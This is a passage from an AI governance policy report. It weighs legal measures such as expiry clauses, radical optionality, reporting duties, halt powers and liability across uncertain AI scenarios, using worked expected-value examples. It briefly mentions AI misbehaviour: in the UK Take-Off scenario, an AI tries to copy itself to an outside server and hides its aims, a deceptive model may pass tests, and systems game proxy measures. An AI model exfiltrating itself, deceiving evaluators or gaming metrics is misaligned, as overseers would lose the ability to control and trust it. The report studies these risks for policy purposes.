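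This is speculative, because nobody has run an institution this way. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as a weak point in that case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since argued more carefully that extremely stable institutions are possible. It is harder to say whether anyone would build them, or whether they would enforce a law from the 2020s. MacAskill replies that rulers have usually tried to hold on to power when they could. That makes lock-in more likely, but it doesn't mean rulers would be likely to lock in limits that someone else had placed on them.

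### Laws that only have to work once

A law can have a permanent effect even after it expires. If a five-year pause on AI development prevents an AI takeover, and the danger then passes, people may still be in control centuries later, even if nobody remembers the pause. In the formula for valuing a law, the share of the effect that lasts would be 1, even though the law lasted only five years.

A law that removes a risk for only a few years can have a large lasting effect only if the danger eventually passes. Suppose AI takeover has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a law removes that risk for five years. If the risk would have ended after those five years anyway, the law permanently raises the chance of avoiding takeover from about 95% to 100%. If the risk instead lasts 500 years, the law raises that chance only from 0.66% to 0.69%.

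How valuable a law looks depends partly on whether it must stay in force to have its effect. For example, a constitutional right might make a good outcome 10 percentage points more likely for as long as it is in force, while a temporary pause might permanently cut the risk of takeover by 2 points. The right looks five times as valuable at first. But with a 1% yearly chance of repeal, it is worth only 0.07 points after 500 years. Including the 10% chance that AI makes the right last raises its value to about 1 point, still less than the pause. If that chance is 30%, the right is worth 2.9 points, more than the pause.

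Many people who think the effects of everything else we do now will fade over time make an exception for human extinction. MacAskill argues that this exception does not cover AI takeover, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Takeover is a long-term disaster only if that civilisation would be worse than one run by people. Someone who feels able to judge that has no obvious reason to refuse all judgements about which human-run futures would be better. One could object that human-run futures resemble each other much more than they resemble an AI-run one, but MacAskill thinks they vary dramatically in value.

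MacAskill also doubts that human extinction would leave the world permanently empty. He thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty only 25% of the time, so someone who considered the replacements as good as humanity would value preventing extinction about 75% less. He estimates that about a third of the variance in the long-run value of the future will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, but if it is roughly right, laws about who owns things and who makes decisions deserve attention alongside laws that prevent disasters.

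### Who gets the stars?

Space law made now could still matter centuries later. If a star system is much easier to defend than to capture, whoever gets it first can keep it, trade it or leave it to their heirs. A rule about first claims would then affect who owns what for a very long time, even if it applied only once. If the rule is first come, first served, the most powerful group at the start of settlement would get almost everything. An auction would favour the richest, and a mistake in an agreed formula could become permanent.

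Space settlement could begin soon after a fast takeoff, so it may be less remote for today's legislators than it sounds. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. The craft could carry AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

The Outer Space Treaty already forbids states to claim territory in space, but any member can leave on a year's notice. Since 2015, American law has also let citizens own what they extract from asteroids. A useful early rule might ban permanent claims outside the solar system until most countries have agreed on how to divide the territory there. The ban would need to last only until then, but it would fail if there were many breaches. Nobody could recall or overtake a probe travelling near the speed of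 light, so governments would have to control launches. Since nobody can yet break such a ban, countries would give up little by signing it today, and their signatures would be weak evidence that they would obey it later.

### What should the law do about digital minds?

Digital minds are AI systems, or digital copies of people, that might have experiences. Nobody knows whether any exist yet, but the first laws about them could be very hard to reverse. Suppose a country with 50 million voters gives every digital mind a vote, and a company then makes 60 million copies of one mind. The copies could outvote everyone else and block any attempt to repeal the law.

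A law that denies digital minds all protection could last just as long. Designers could create minds that suffer but never object, so no protest movement would form to change the law. MacAskill worries more broadly that moral progress may depend on new generations whose values nobody has chosen for them. If each generation designs the next to share its opinions, its mistakes may become permanent.

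A cautious legislature could therefore forbid cruelty to systems that might be conscious, forbid designing minds with unshakeable loyalty to a party or ruler, and decide later whether AI systems may vote. Property is a harder question because Salib and Goldstein's plan to keep the peace by letting AI systems own things might require a decision quite soon, but an owner that never dies can accumulate wealth for centuries. A legislature could let AI systems earn and spend money while limiting how much they may hold. *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's follow-up essay for Forethought, offers only "potential actions, at this stage", and that caution seems right when even the basic facts are unknown.

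### How easy should it be to amend a constitution?

The history of constitutions suggests that making a rule hard to change can shorten its life. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is fairly hard to amend. They suggest that a leader who can change an inconvenient rule legally has less reason to throw out the whole constitution.

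But a constitution that survives may no longer contain the rule that mattered. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions but had them amended to allow their own re-election. A legislature that wants to preserve a particular limit, such as a ban on AI police who answer to a single person, cannot assume that easy amendment will help. Public support may help more, since Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions approved by voters or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies, though not in dictatorships.

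Today, people with a bad constitution that is nearly impossible to amend can eventually ignore it or write a new one. An AI that enforced the exact text would stop them, leaving the amendment procedure as the only way to correct a mistake. Before a government hands enforcement to AI, it should make sure that people can still change the rules and that the AI will enforce the amended version. Sweden, for example, changes its fundamental laws through two parliamentary votes with an election between them, which gives voters a chance to object without giving a small minority a permanent veto.

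### Should early rules expire?

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that constitutions should expire after 19 years because, as Elkins told the Illinois News Bureau, he "thought the dead should not rule the living". The typical constitution since then has lasted about that long.

Freitas-Groff's results give a modern reason to agree with him. If policies survive mainly because people stop thinking about them, bad policies will survive too. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law. This is especially useful for early AI laws, because the people writing them know so little about the systems the laws will eventually govern.

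The best argument for entrenchment is that later legislators may be worse. Suppose a legislature is 70% sure that a rule is right. Each century, a right rule does one unit of good and a wrong one does one unit of harm. If the rule stays in force for ten centuries, its expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

Now suppose it expires after one century, by which time everyone knows whether it was right. People drop it if it was wrong. If it was right, they renew it for the other nine centuries with probability r. The expected value is

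0.7 × (1 + 9r) − 0.3

At r = 0.9 this is about 6.1, so expiry is better, but at r = 0.5 it is about 3.6, so entrenchment is better. The two options are equally good at about r = 0.57. The choice therefore depends on how much the legislature trusts its successors. Someone who expects a would-be dictator to control parliament when the rule comes up for renewal should set r close to zero.

That suggests treating rules that give rulers power differently from rules that limit it. A president's emergency power to halt AI training should expire unless the legislature renews it, because a ruler could use a temporary power to gain a longer one. A ban on using AI to cancel elections should stay in force unless people amend it, because letting it expire would help the person it was meant to stop. AI-enforced treaties could also start with limited terms. MacAskill thinks some of them would benefit both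 sides by avoiding war, but he does not assume they should last forever.

Expiry dates need care when nobody knows when takeoff will begin. If Congress created a halt power in 2027 and set it to expire in 2030, the power might lapse during the decisive period. Congress could vote on renewal every year from 2028, with each successful vote extending the power to three years from the vote. Congress would then have at least two years' warning before the power expired, and a president who wanted to keep it would have to seek renewal every year.

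## Which legal measures are worth having when nobody knows which scenario is coming?

A legislature has to choose its AI laws before it knows when transformative AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or whether anyone can control it. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, and his colleague Charlie Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later (Winter and Bullock, 2026).

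### What is radical optionality?

The published essay makes four assumptions: transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; a technology with such large military and civilian uses will need some government oversight; and governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight. A preview version, Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, lists a fifth, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. Without that assumption, the argument can also appeal to people who expect AI to do more harm than good.

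The first recommended measures require developers to share information. Transparency laws such as SB 53 make developers publish their safety plans so that academics and campaigners can examine them. Reporting laws make developers give a government agency more sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months. According to Winter and Bullock, none of those companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

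Whistleblower protection would help officials learn what companies don't tell them. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may have no protection unless the company is also breaking a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when the company has done nothing illegal. This matters because a dangerous release can be lawful. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

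Governments also need people who can test models. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in statute and increase its funding. They also propose hiring more experts than today's rules require, so that extra staff are available in a crisis.

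Better security for model weights also leaves governments more options. Asking a company to delay a dangerous model achieves little if a foreign state has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock suggest security standards that would be voluntary, but required for companies that want federal contracts, as cybersecurity standards already are for American defence contractors.

The strategy is "radical" because its proponents would put an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital into it. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify this, given how much is at stake. The argument is persuasive for money but less so for political capital, since legislatures have little time for AI bills.

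### Why not trust the market, or ban first?

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing law and otherwise lets companies build what they like. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulation of nuclear power probably led to many deaths, because people kept burning dirtier fuels. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI has comparable military uses, governments will regulate it to some extent, and may do it badly if they are unprepared. The export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 fits that warning.

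The strictest form of the precautionary principle would forbid a new AI system until its developer proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm a ban can do, including the loss of AI that might prevent a pandemic or a war. Research would also probably continue in authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock object less to versions that weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of waiting.

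They also doubt that officials can predict a technology well enough to write detailed rules for it. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the further risk that European regulators will adopt precautionary rules without the expertise to enforce them.

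Bullock (2026) considers radical optionality compatible with both liability and private regulators.

### What is an option worth?

An invented example shows when preparing is better than acting now. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will be dangerous and a 70% chance that it will be safe. A strict rule now would gain 6 units of value in the dangerous world and lose 3 in the safe one, where it only delays useful products. Its expected value is

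0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.3

Doing nothing is worth 0, so it is slightly better.

Suppose the legislature instead creates a standing authority that lets officials impose the same rule later. It costs 0.2 to set up. In the safe world, officials wrongly use it 10% of the time. In the dangerous world, they use it in time with probability q. The authority is worth

0.3 × 6 × q − 0.7 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.8q − 0.41

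That is 1.03 if q is 0.8, but −0.23 if q is 0.1. The authority breaks even when q is about 0.23. For comparison, knowing for certain which world was coming, at no cost, would be worth 1.8.

A fast takeoff lowers q, the chance that officials see the evidence, decide to act and get the developer to obey. If each step has about a 93% chance of success, q is 0.8. If a fast takeoff cuts those chances to 50%, 40% and 50%, q falls to 0.1. Better reporting might raise the chance that officials see the evidence to 90%, but q would still be only 0.18.

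An "if-then" rule, which Winter and Bullock suggest as one form of flexible regulation, could help more. The statute would name a trigger in advance, such as fully automated AI research. If the trigger raised the chance of a timely decision from 40% to 80%, q would be 0.36 and the authority would be worth about 0.24. But a trigger can go off by mistake, and if wrongful use doubled to 20%, the value would fall to about 0.03.

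The best choice also depends on how likely danger is:

| q | Do nothing if the chance of danger is | Create the authority if it is | Pass the strict rule if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Below 10% | 10–64% | Above 64% |
| 0.5 | Below 15% | 15–44% | Above 44% |
| 0.1 | Below 33% | Never | Above 33% |

If officials are unlikely to act in time, a legislature should either regulate now or leave AI alone, depending on how likely it thinks danger is. The pause power in the earlier example did better in a fast takeoff than in a slow one because a timely halt gained five times as much. Here the gain is the same in both, so the only difference is that officials are less likely to act in time in a fast takeoff.

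The example also treats wrongful use as an honest mistake with a loss of 3. The loss could be much larger if a president used the authority to shut down companies that refused to help him stay in power. If the loss were about 18, even an authority with q at 0.8 would be worth nothing.

Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They see the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers. They think better information and testing are much harder to abuse. They would also require governments to use law-following AI.

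However, without a halt power, well-informed officials might have to ask Congress for one during the emergency, which could make q almost zero in a fast takeoff. Radical optionality therefore offers less protection in a fast takeoff than the worked example suggests, unless a legislature adds a halt power, which Winter and Bullock hesitate to recommend. A narrow power with a named trigger, prompt court review and an expiry date might be a reasonable compromise. A reader who liked Bullock's summary said that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

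### How can an AI law do harm?

Lawmakers often cannot directly regulate what they care about, so they use a proxy. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for how carefully people drive. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an earlier paper by Winter and Bullock, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule becomes useless or even harmful because its proxy stops working. The idea comes from AI safety research on systems that can score well on the measure their designers chose without doing what the designers wanted.

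California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold meant to reassure start-ups. That seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. But by January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best reasoning models, and the final training run for its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. R1 showed that training cost was no longer a reliable guide to ability, though not that R1 itself was dangerous enough to need the rules.

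Thresholds based on computing power can fail in the same way. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better algorithms halve that number each year. After three years, it takes 5 × 10^25. A law that applies above 10^26, like the FRONTIER Act, would then not cover new models with the same ability. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, harmless models may cross the threshold, so the law may cost more while protecting people less.

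Tests are proxies too, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how metrics get worse as people optimise for them. It criticises the habit of simply replacing each failed test with another, and favours oversight that can detect when its own measurements are becoming unreliable. For instance, a regulator might compare test scores with later incidents and stop relying on a test if models that pass it keep causing harm.

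Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can usually update a definition faster than a legislature can. The EU's AI Act partly does this. Its AI Office has considerable discretion over which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but it cannot change the Act's choice to regulate models instead of companies. That choice often makes it unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow.

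Another remedy is to regulate how people use AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators focus on AI's uses and impact. Governments wrote many of their rules for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, but generative AI differs in its training, outputs and supply chains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports the criticism that rules for models hold back useful products while doing little to prevent harm. It finds many such criticisms compelling but does not try to settle the debate. A rule about uses would not cover an AI that a developer runs only inside its own company, unless the law counted the developer's research as a use.

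A bad rule does more harm if it is hard to repeal. In the worked example, suppose the legislature could repeal the strict rule early enough to cut the loss in the safe world from 3 to 1. The rule would then be worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1, slightly more than the standing authority at its best. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on how long a bad rule would stay in force.

The evidence on how hard laws are to undo is mixed. Freitas-Groff found that narrowly passed state policies often last for generations, and Winter and Bullock also think regulation is harder to undo than people expect. But the EU and Colorado have already relaxed their AI laws. A rule that burdens powerful companies may be fairly easy to weaken, while one that protects them from competitors could last much longer.

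Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to pre-emption. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to reverse and might not be followed by federal rules soon. They would have Congress override state laws only after it has decided what should replace them, even if it decides that nothing should.

### Could courts manage with the law they already have?

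In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further and argues for doing less. He thinks societies tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then regulate it. People have panicked over novels, comic books, radio and video games, and he sees the same pattern with AI. He would usually leave new technology to general law on injury, contract, property and crime, much of which judges have developed case by case. He argues that this law still covers fraud and other harms when they involve a new technology.

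He has several reasons to distrust new statutes. Legislators cannot gather enough detailed knowledge to regulate a technology that changes quickly. Large companies care intensely about the rules while most voters do not, so the companies tend to shape them. Early rules may also lock in the first designs and discourage experiments. Agencies have to follow so many procedures to change a rule that they often avoid changing it, which lawyers call ossification. Ossification is a problem for Winter and Bullock too, since an agency that never updates its definition of an advanced model is no more flexible than a statute.

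Congress could exempt such updates from the usual procedures, but Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict. They would limit what an agency may decide and put elected politicians in charge of supervising it.

Dickinson's argument works best for harms that courts can recognise and repair. If a chatbot falsely accuses a teacher of theft, a judge can apply defamation law without a special statute. The argument also works better with long timelines, as precedent generally does. Some evidence supports his worry about industry influence, since the state AI laws that passed in 2025 required little beyond what leading companies already did.

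It works less well for catastrophe. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are under pressure to outdo their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Liability, the common law's answer, fails if the company cannot pay or no court survives. Old panics about comic books are also a poor guide to a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon. And a new statute can fill a real gap, as the 1938 drug law did.

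A legislature that does nothing may also get more government interference than it expected. In 2026 the administration blocked and reviewed AI models without a comprehensive AI law to guide it. A clear statute with a right of appeal could have restrained officials better. Dickinson could fairly reply that courts should enforce the limits of existing powers, but a court may rule long after a model has left the market.

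### How do whole strategies compare?

A government might also choose a broad strategy before choosing individual laws. Under cooperative development, several developers keep building AI while governments require transparency and testing, and also support defences such as better cybersecurity. Under a strategic advantage approach, one country or alliance tries to build aligned AI first, perhaps using export controls and nationalisation. A global moratorium, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, stops development above a certain level until researchers know more.

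Cooperative development looks best if alignment is fairly easy or transformative AI is more than about twenty years away. This approach needs time for defences to spread, and the pressure to race may be too strong if AI arrives within three years. Strategic advantage becomes more attractive if timelines are fairly short and alignment is moderately hard, since a single project might be run more carefully than several competing ones. If nobody can solve alignment soon, it hardly matters who wins the race, and a moratorium is the best of the three unless timelines are long.

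That comparison assumes that a government could carry out any of the strategies, but a moratorium is by far the hardest to achieve. A failed moratorium could be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers. An advantage of cooperative development is that a country can still switch to a national project or a moratorium later. If it starts by racing instead, its rivals may no longer trust its offers of a treaty.

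Another way to deal with uncertainty is to look for things that several plans need. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five American proposals from 2023 and 2024. They came from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, academic researchers, California's legislature (SB 1047) and four US senators. (Mina Narayanan, the lead author, is not the Arvind Narayanan who sees AI as a normal technology.)

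All five relied on safety standards, company disclosures, and information sharing between developers, users and government. Four assumed that the government has enough technical talent, and four assumed that there are outside auditors who can examine advanced AI. They agreed much less on techniques, such as watermarking AI-generated content or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. Only SB 1047 assumed that developers can shut a model down completely.

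If several plans share an assumption, making it true helps whichever of them a government later adopts. This is a good reason to train auditors and hire technical staff now. But a shared assumption can still be wrong. Narayanan and colleagues point out that auditors often lack independence and clear standards, so four of the five plans could fail for the same reason. The five plans were also chosen as case studies, so they cannot represent everything a government might do.

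The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that officials can use to test policies. It combines six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely available it is and how well countries cooperate. The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that officials can add their own and consider what would change.

The value of requiring a licence to develop the most advanced AI depends on the scenario. In the Open Frontier scenario, freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones and companies in many countries compete, so an American or British licensing law would leave much of the danger unaddressed. In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies dominate. The law would be easier to enforce, at least in the United States, but it might help those companies keep out competitors.

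Take-Off is the hardest test for radical optionality. In that scenario, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials and developers, racing China, dismiss the concerns, partly because the AI hides its aims well. A whistleblower law might have protected whoever leaked the memo, but it would not have made anyone act on the warning. The government would also have needed a rule requiring the developer to stop until outside experts had investigated.

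The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they can show how a law might fail but not how much to worry about it. One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regret, the gap between what a measure achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same world. For the invented example, the regrets are:

| Choice | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 0 | 3 |
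| Do nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Standing authority, q = 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Standing authority, q = 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants to minimise the worst possible regret would choose the authority if q is above about 0.53 and the strict rule if it is lower. With q at 0.1 and a 30% chance of danger, doing nothing has the highest expected value, but the strict rule has the smallest worst-case regret. Two people can therefore agree about how AI and officials will behave and still choose different measures because one of them is more cautious.

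### Seven measures side by side

The table below shows whether each scenario moves a measure up or down a legislature's list of priorities, compared with a slow takeoff, long timelines and AI that reliably obeys its users. The directions are judgements based on the evidence in this report, and a country that already has one of these laws would rank the rest differently.

| Measure | If takeoff is fast | If timelines are short | If AI is hard to control |
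|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | Down. Officials have less time to act on what they learn. | Up. States can bring such laws into force within one or two years. | Little change. Staff might expose a misaligned model or, if AI is obedient, a planned coup. |
| Government testing capacity | Down. New models may appear faster than officials can test them. | Down. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. | Could go either way. There is more to find, but a deceptive model may pass. |
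| Security for model weights | Up. A thief could quickly turn a stolen model into a large lead. | Up. Governments can start with conditions in their own contracts. | Little change. Security keeps thieves out but may not keep a capable model in. |
| Standing authority to halt development | Could go either way. A timely halt may achieve more, but officials are less likely to manage one. | Up. There may be no time to write the law once the evidence arrives. | Up. A halt can stop a dangerous model, whereas if AI is obedient the greater worry is a ruler who abuses the power. |
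| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Down. Catastrophe may come before the first lawsuit ends. | Down. Legislatures have to change the law, and insurers have to learn to price the risk. | Down. After an AI takeover, nobody could sue. |
| Treaty to slow development | Could go either way. Researchers need the delay more, but countries have less time to agree. | Down. Countries may need years to negotiate inspections. | Up. Delay gives researchers time to work on alignment. |
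| Duty to build law-following AI | Down. Engineers have less time to check each new model. | Down. Nobody yet knows how to make such AI reliable. | Down. An AI that rejects its developers' aims may reject the law too. |
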